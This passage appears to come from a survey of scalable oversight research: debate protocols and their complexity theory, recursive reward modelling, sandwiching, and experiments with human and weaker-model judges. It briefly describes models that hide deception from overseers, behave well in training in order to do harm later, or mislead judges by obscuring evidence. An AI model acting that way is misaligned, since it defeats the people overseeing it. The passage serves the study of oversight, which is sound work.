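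Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability for each one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim that a person can judge. Alice has to know which of Bob's probabilities are wrong, whereas the critic in the 2018 game had to know where the flaw was.

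Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90 percent is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw from herself has not helped her. If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time, because Bob's doubt was unjustified.

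A cautious Bob could abuse this. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, and they are. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that he has no idea which. This rejects the conclusion completely but casts only 1 percent doubt on each subclaim, so Alice can win back only 0.01 on whichever one she picks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a number $\rho$ to measure how vulnerable an argument is to this move. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. For the 100 subclaims, $\rho$ is 100, since 1 percent of doubt about each can overturn the conclusion. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a $\rho$ of only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to stop supporting the drug before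 the claim fails. The rules multiply the stakes by $\rho$ in each round, so that what an honest Alice wins later outweighs what she lost earlier to Bob's excessive doubt.

The main theorem shows that if Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, where $d$ is the number of times she splits the argument. If she argues dishonestly, a Bob who needs only limited computing power compared with hers can hold her average payoff down to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit holds even if her argument is unstable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true arguments. Developers could also use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training had worked.

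Bob can counter Alice without finding the truth, as long as he gives probabilities that she cannot tell apart from it. The proof constructs these probabilities by repeatedly playing Alice against herself and correcting any errors she can detect. The correction method comes from online learning, the field of Christiano's dissertation, although he is not an author of the paper.

However, the limit on Bob's work can be very large. It grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split, so every extra subclaim multiplies it by eight. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. This is a problem because arguments usually become stable by resting on many pieces of evidence. Bob must also keep his errors smaller than Alice's guaranteed payoff, and his work grows with the inverse square of that margin. After three splits, the payoff is 1 in 256 if $\rho$ is 4 and 1 in 100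 million if $\rho$ is 100. The theorem is therefore most useful for shallow arguments with a few subclaims and some redundancy. It also proves only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would still have to find him.

### How much the judge has to read

The 2023 paper counted how many questions a protocol puts to people. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) examined how much of a debate a judge has to read. It defined the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and everything the debaters wrote, to decide the problem correctly.

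Suppose the judge could settle the question by running a circuit of a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, which takes 20 bits because $2^{20}$ is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For a circuit of $s$ gates, the judge reads about $\log_2 s + 3$ bits.

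The judge in any ordinary debate is a program of polynomial size, so Alice can write out the judge's work in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading $O(\log n)$ bits, for a question of $n$ bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on the length of the question. A judge cannot do much better, because someone who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach at most $2^{\ell}$ different places. If every bit of the question matters, $\ell$ must therefore be at least $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits.

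The result also connects debate to an open problem in circuit complexity. Proving that some problem in P needs a judge to read $\log_2 n + 6$ bits would show that the problem needs circuits of at least $8n$ gates. The best lower bound proved for any explicit problem is about $5n$, so even this small lower bound for debate would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

The result is less useful to human judges than it looks. Twenty of the 23 bits only specify where to look, and the other three concern a logic gate, which is far easier to check than whether a clause is fair. The model has no human oracle, and its debaters again have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed both gaps as open problems.

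### Doing without the second debater

Every result so far needs two debaters of similar ability, at least one of whom has a reason to be honest. In July 2026, Chen and two colleagues, all at MIT, argued that developers may not be able to count on this, and went back to a single prover. One of the colleagues, Yael Kalai, had helped invent the doubly-efficient proofs that the 2023 paper is named after.

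Because a single prover cannot handle every computation that consults an oracle, Chen and colleagues restricted themselves to robust computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the check goes like this:

1. Alice runs the whole procedure and lists every question she put to the oracle, with its answer. She sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, which commits her to it.
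2. She gives a short cryptographic proof that she has a list with this fingerprint, and that the procedure reaches her conclusion if the listed answers are right.
3. The verifier picks $2/\epsilon$ entries at random, and Alice has to reveal them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

If the procedure still reaches the right conclusion with up to 5 percent of its answers wrong, the verifier checks 40 random entries, whether the list has a thousand or a million. When more than 5 percent of the answers are false, these checks miss every false one at most 13 percent of the time. Repeating the whole exchange makes a successful lie as unlikely as the verifier wants. The protocol is secure only against cheaters with limited computing power, but the paper also gives a slower protocol that is secure against any cheater.

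Chen and colleagues also covered oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula that raises its variables only to small powers. For these oracles, the verifier needs only one question. But that question may be about a point with no ordinary meaning, like the plan with five gardens that makes the sum-check protocol fail. Chen and colleagues had databases in mind, which can be extended to such points, but a person's opinion can't be.

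Robustness precisely defines the second kind of argument that Barnes and Christiano thought trustworthy. Like doubly-efficient debate, it is limited to cases where the verifier already has a description of the procedure that Alice should follow. Chen and colleagues left open the harder case, where nobody knows how to do the task.

### The UK institute's programme

Chen and colleagues had support from the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Irving worked at the institute after DeepMind, and debate became a large part of its alignment research. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (May 2025), Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues set out how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Their argument for getting the training signal right combines debate, guarantees about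 how thoroughly training explores possible behaviour, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

The theoretical work is meant to supply the third part of that sum. The institute's alignment team also told theorists which results it could use. Chen and colleagues quote its view that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize", meaning that it must still hold with access to an oracle such as human judgement.

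Irving and Simon Marshall wrote the 2026 query-complexity paper from the institute, with Brown-Cohen and Piliouras at DeepMind, Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers. Newman and Szegedy were well known in complexity theory long before anyone proposed debate as a safety method. Szegedy had helped to prove the PCP theorem, which shows that a verifier can check a suitably written proof by reading three randomly chosen bits. One step in the query-complexity paper uses a theorem that Newman published in 1991. By July 2026 Irving had left the institute and gave his affiliation as Resolution.

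In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, paid for safety research at OpenAI in the hope of making the subject respectable. By 2026 a government was paying MIT theorists to work on it. Researchers still posted their work on forums. For example, Hilton and colleagues published their safety case both on LessWrong and as a paper.

### Judges who make mistakes

The most serious objection to this theory is that its judges are not much like people. In most of the theorems, the oracle that represents human judgment is correct by definition, and a protocol succeeds if it reaches the same verdict as a long, careful consultation of the oracle would. If people would answer a question wrongly even after careful thought, a successful protocol will give the same wrong answer.

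Brown-Cohen and colleagues conceded in 2023 that "Human judgement is fallible in many ways". Their random oracle covers people who disagree or answer inconsistently, but they left open whether a debate can succeed when the oracle is simply wrong about some questions. In their 2025 paper, they instead defend stability as a reasonable requirement for any argument that rests on human judgement. They argue that a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many rough opinions is suspect, whether or not a debate is involved. Chen and colleagues make a similar case for robustness, and suggest making fragile tasks robust by rewording questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

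Redundancy and stability work well against scattered errors but are weaker against errors that people share, such as the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues in 2018. If each of 101 judges independently has a 60 percent chance of making the same mistake, the majority will make it about 98 percent of the time, so redundancy makes the wrong answer more likely. Stability doesn't help either, because it limits the effect of small doubts about each subclaim, and a bias can be large.

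Hilton and colleagues dealt with this by openly listing good human input as a separate part of their sum. The theorems therefore don't address how well real people judge, which Barnes's experiments were trying to find out. They do show what a lab would get if the human input were good enough, and which arguments would fail even then.

### Changes to the rules

The 2018 theorem gave a reason to believe in a game whose main parts came from elsewhere, and later theory changed the game itself. Choosing random events jointly solves a problem that Irving and colleagues had stated but could not solve. In prover-estimator debate, the debater who made the argument chooses what to dispute, instead of the critic. That rule would be hard to arrive at by watching people argue, since the critic picks the weak point in ordinary debate.

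Experiments also contributed to the theory. Cross-examination began as a remedy for vague language, and the 2023 paper made it the core of its most efficient protocols. Barnes and Christiano were already scoring debaters' probabilities in 2020. Theoretical work later added a way to set the stakes so that an honest debater could win while admitting to not knowing which step is wrong.

The stakes depend on $\rho$, so the definition of stability is part of the rules. The original preprint measured doubt about a subclaim conditionally on the other subclaims, and its main theorem did not follow from that definition. Lijie Chen of Berkeley, with Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found the error and fixed it by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead. The July 2026 version lists all three as authors.

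## How other researchers adopted and redefined scalable oversight

While theorists worked out what a judge could check in principle, other researchers trained models and ran tests with people. These researchers also adopted the term "scalable oversight", and by 2022 they were using it for a harder problem than the one it referred to in the 2016 paper.

### Recursive reward modelling

In November 2018, a month after OpenAI's paper on amplification, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) set out a DeepMind plan for training agents to do what their users intend. The plan builds on reward modelling, the method behind RLHF. It assumes that models can learn what a user wants and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

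Judging isn't easier for a yes-or-no question, because anyone who can tell whether "yes" is correct could have answered it. Leike and colleagues thought that asking for an explanation as well would usually fix this. Sometimes, though, the user can't judge the result at all. It might be machine code, a folded protein, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take a long time to appear. Recursive reward modelling is meant for such cases:

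1. The user trains an agent, $A_1$, on work the user can judge alone.
2. $A_1$ helps the user to judge $A_2$, which does harder work.
3. $A_2$ helps the user to judge $A_3$, and so on.

Suppose $A_2$ is learning to write fantasy novels. The user can't read every draft, so $A_1$ summarises the plot, checks the spelling and describes how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user can train $A_1$ with ordinary feedback.

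The method fails if the user forgets something that matters. If $A_1$ never checks whether the novel copies another book, $A_2$ can learn to plagiarise and still be rated highly. Leike and colleagues suggested training one agent to propose how to divide up the evaluation and another to point out what the proposal leaves out. They did not know whether early agents' mistakes would grow in later ones.

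They described the method as a form of iterated amplification that replaces imitation with reward modelling, so the user judges results and does not have to demonstrate how to split a question. They also borrowed the debate paper's analogy with complexity theory, which they credited. In their version, the agent proposes $x$ and the assistant replies with $y$, as in $\exists x\,\forall y.\,\varphi(x,y)$.

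Leike and colleagues drew two lessons from the analogy. The first is that the widespread belief that P and NP differ supports the assumption that judging is easier than producing. The second is that the method might cover a very wide range of tasks, since mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with alternating quantifiers. The second lesson is weak, because a statement can be easy to write and very hard to prove or disprove. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" needs only a couple of quantifiers, and nobody has proved it. The formula also requires $x$ to survive the most damaging reply, which describes a critic better than an assistant who summarises plots. The method's three steps don't depend on the analogy.

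Leike and colleagues' DeepMind paper cites a post from Christiano's blog, unlike OpenAI's papers on amplification and debate. They thanked Christiano, Irving, Barnes and Stuhlmüller for detailed feedback, along with Bostrom and Toby Ord. DeepMind's version of scalable oversight therefore came from people already in close contact with the blog writers and OpenAI.

### An overview that began as a forum post

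Hubinger's May 2020 overview compared eleven proposals. Five are versions of amplification, one is recursive reward modelling and one is debate. The overview began as a post on the Alignment Forum, and two people helped him turn it into a paper.

Hubinger asked of each proposal whether people would want a model that pursued the training objective, whether training would actually produce such a model, whether a developer could use the method without falling behind less careful rivals, and whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. He thought most earlier writing had concentrated on the first question and neglected the second.

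In one of Hubinger's proposals, the overseer also checks for deception, with a person and an earlier version of the model inspecting the new model. The earlier version is at least as strong as anything the new model has learned to imitate. Hubinger pointed out that the new model might still become stronger than its teachers by finding a more compact way to do the same work. Even a weaker model might escape detection if hiding deception is easier than finding it.

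### Cotra's sandwiching proposal

The proposals went beyond the available evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested a way to test them in a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum. She was writing for herself and said that Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to prioritize such work.

Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3. The model was trained on so much medical text that it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to continue a prompt the way a random internet user might. She wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had it.

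Sandwiching is an experiment with a model whose ability at some task lies between that of two groups of people:

1. Experts train the model with their own demonstrations and feedback, which sets a standard.
2. Non-experts try to train it equally well without any help from the experts.
3. The experimenters compare the two results.

In a translation test, for example, bilingual people would set the standard, and people who speak only English and have a dictionary would try to match it. They could split the work, as in HCH, or have models explain their choices, as in debate. Sandwiching is a way to test supervision methods before any AI system is better than every expert.

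Cotra wanted tasks with no simple automatic score. She excluded Go, where the rules determine who won, and preferred "fuzzy" work such as giving advice or telling stories. The closest existing example she knew of was a 2020 project that Christiano had led at OpenAI, in which a model learned from human feedback to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than the posters' own, but raters could still judge them without much help.

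She also thought the work would help the field grow. She believed conceptual alignment research required an unusual kind of taste, but that a good software engineer might retrain for sandwiching projects in six to twelve months. The projects could also produce results that impressed mainstream machine learning researchers. She called this a secondary benefit, but it was openly a plan to win academic standing for concerns that had developed on forums.

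Cotra acknowledged that sandwiching was not designed to catch a model that behaves well in training so that it can do harm later. Yudkowsky and Hubinger commented on a draft between 1 and 3 March, and Bensinger published their remarks in *MIRI comments on Cotra's "Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models"*. One reader gave an 80 percent chance that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem across many fields without a major conceptual advance. The reader argued that people have faced similar problems for centuries, yet a business owner who knows no law still tends to get a worse contract from a lawyer than one who is also a lawyer. Another reader objected that some questions have no agreed experts, and that if experts and non-experts disagree about abortion, matching the experts' answers may not be a success.

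### The Anthropic experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first experiment based on the proposal, which they called "as-yet-untested". Most of them worked at Anthropic, and the group included Amodei and Chris Olah, the 2016 paper's lead authors. The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge of subjects such as law. QuALITY contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes.

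Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and another 100 without it. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. The participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation at any time.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
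| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model outscored both the model alone and their own unaided attempts by about ten points or more, which they could not have done by copying its answers. The margin is encouraging, but it comes from four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues dropped the best participant from each group. Those two had scored 84 and 89 percent without help, so they were not the non-experts the design required. Dropping them also made it harder to notice cases where the model's help was useless.

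The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their combined vote reached 99 percent confidence, the highest the scale allowed. They were wrong on about 16 of these, when that level of confidence should have meant about one error. An overseer without an answer key could not have told which answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues warned that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use, because the participants sometimes believed plausible-sounding false claims.

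Some of the participants' tactics resemble rules that theorists use. The participants learned by trial and error to ask about each possible answer separately and to restart the conversation between questions, so that the model could not make its answers consistent with earlier ones. Cross-examination in debate relies on the same idea.

### What changed between the post and the experiment

Bowman and colleagues followed Cotra's design closely and listed their departures from it. Their non-experts could only talk to the model, instead of training it as Cotra had proposed. They used an answer key in place of experts. They also told participants the correct answer after each question to help them learn which tactics worked. A real overseer would not have that information to help decide when a method had become reliable.

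The tasks also changed. Cotra wanted fuzzy work, and a multiple-choice exam is close to the opposite. The exam made the experiment possible because anyone can score it in seconds, but it didn't test the kind of work she thought most important.

The test questions came from two academic datasets, QuALITY and MMLU. Several of the researchers who created QuALITY, including Bowman, came from language-processing research, and Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2016 paper, had helped to create MMLU. Without these datasets or something similar, the experiment would have taken far longer to set up. The only reference linked to complexity theory is the debate paper, which Bowman and colleagues cite for debate as one method that sandwiching could test. Academic methods made Cotra's idea measurable but narrower, and added no theory to it.

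Bowman and colleagues credited Ajeya Cotra repeatedly and thanked her for feedback, but later writers have not always credited her. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the sandwiching paradigm to the paper in which Bowman and colleagues reported their question-answering experiment. A reader who followed that citation would date the idea a year too late and think it came from an AI company instead of a forum.

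### From too expensive to too hard

The definition of scalable oversight changed over the same years:

- In 2016, Amodei and colleagues applied it to goals that are "too expensive to be frequently evaluated" in training.
- In 2018, Leike and colleagues described it as the problem of training an agent with "sparse human feedback".
- In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task requires.
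- In 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, defined it as supervising systems "more intelligent than humans".

Unlimited money and patience would be enough to solve the problem as defined in 2016, but not as defined in 2022. The two tasks in the Anthropic experiment happen to show the difference. People given plenty of time answer about 94 percent of the QuALITY questions correctly, so the difficulty came from the five-minute limit. More time would not help much with an MMLU question on property law if the reader has never studied law and can't look anything up.

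Leike and colleagues still treated scalable oversight and informed oversight, Christiano's name for the harder problem, as separate. They called scalable oversight a narrower version of the problem they wanted to solve, and listed informed oversight among the ideas closest to their own. By 2022, researchers were using "scalable oversight", the name from the 2016 paper, for both problems. Bowman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both cite that paper for their definitions.

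The academic paper supplied the name, but much of its current meaning was already on Christiano's blog by May 2016. Citations for the modern definition lead back to the paper, which omits the harder half of that definition.

### Weaker models as judges

The overseer has also changed, from a person with little time in 2016 to a smaller AI model judging a larger one in many recent experiments. Researchers use a model because it is inexpensive and they can vary how weak it is.

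In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models, each made up of a stronger model and a weaker judge, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. In one pair, the stronger model could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5 percent. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic (the same model in a second role) said whether it agreed, and the judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer without a critic.

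The researchers scored judges on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. With their main instructions, the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of critic and judge, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong answers. It made no real difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs.

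Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Once a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can check it without further argument, so tasks like these can't show whether a long debate would help with a question that no single fact settles. The result is therefore limited evidence against the theory of debate, which gets its power from many alternating turns. The experiment also depended on answers that a computer could check, which a real overseer would not have.

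Carro and colleagues chose questions that are harder to settle and used human judges in several experiments. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

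Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. After reading a debate between models that knew far more than they did, people were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Groups did better, and with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed, but that gain, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

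AI judges started with much higher scores and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Discussion among judges was also risky, because in panels of similar judges, those in the minority who were right gave up their answers more often than those who were wrong switched to the right one.

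The best procedure may depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of models, the cooperative procedure raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 percent on average, but with the stronger judges it did worse than debate. The paper's proposed explanation is that a strong judge can learn from watching two models argue against each other, while a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreement.

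### Related academic work with other roots

Some academic researchers reached similar problems from the theory of proofs. In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs in 1985, and three colleagues asked how someone with little data could check a model trained by someone with much more. For example, a hospital with a few hundred patient records might hire a company with millions to train a diagnostic model. The hospital wants to check that the model is close to the best available without collecting millions of records itself. In an interactive proof for this problem, the company is the prover and the hospital is the verifier.

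This extends Goldwasser's earlier work on checking the results of hired computers, so its origin can be explained without safety blogs. It is closer to the 2016 meaning of scalable oversight than to the current one, because the hospital's problem is a shortage of the data that determine which model is best, and nobody has to judge an argument they can't follow.

Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in the same year. They trained a weak verifier network to find the right answer and a stronger prover network to persuade it of a particular answer, whether or not that answer was true. They wanted the verifier to learn which kinds of evidence it could rely on. The vocabulary comes from complexity theory, but training a persuader against a weaker judge is also the central idea of debate, which OpenAI researchers had published three years earlier. The resemblance could come from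 either direct influence or a shared source in the theory of proofs.

In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues applied such games to language models, training provers to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues think these games and debate share the intuition that an adversary improves oversight. They also note that the games reward reasoning that is easy to check, while debate is meant to reward true conclusions.

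*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a conversation between a user and a single model as an interactive proof, a concept from complexity theory, and cites the OpenAI papers on amplification and debate. Earlier experiments had shown that a lone model can mislead a judge by obscuring the evidence. In this protocol, the user therefore accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance were one in four and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass five checks about once in a thousand attempts, however persuasive the model was.
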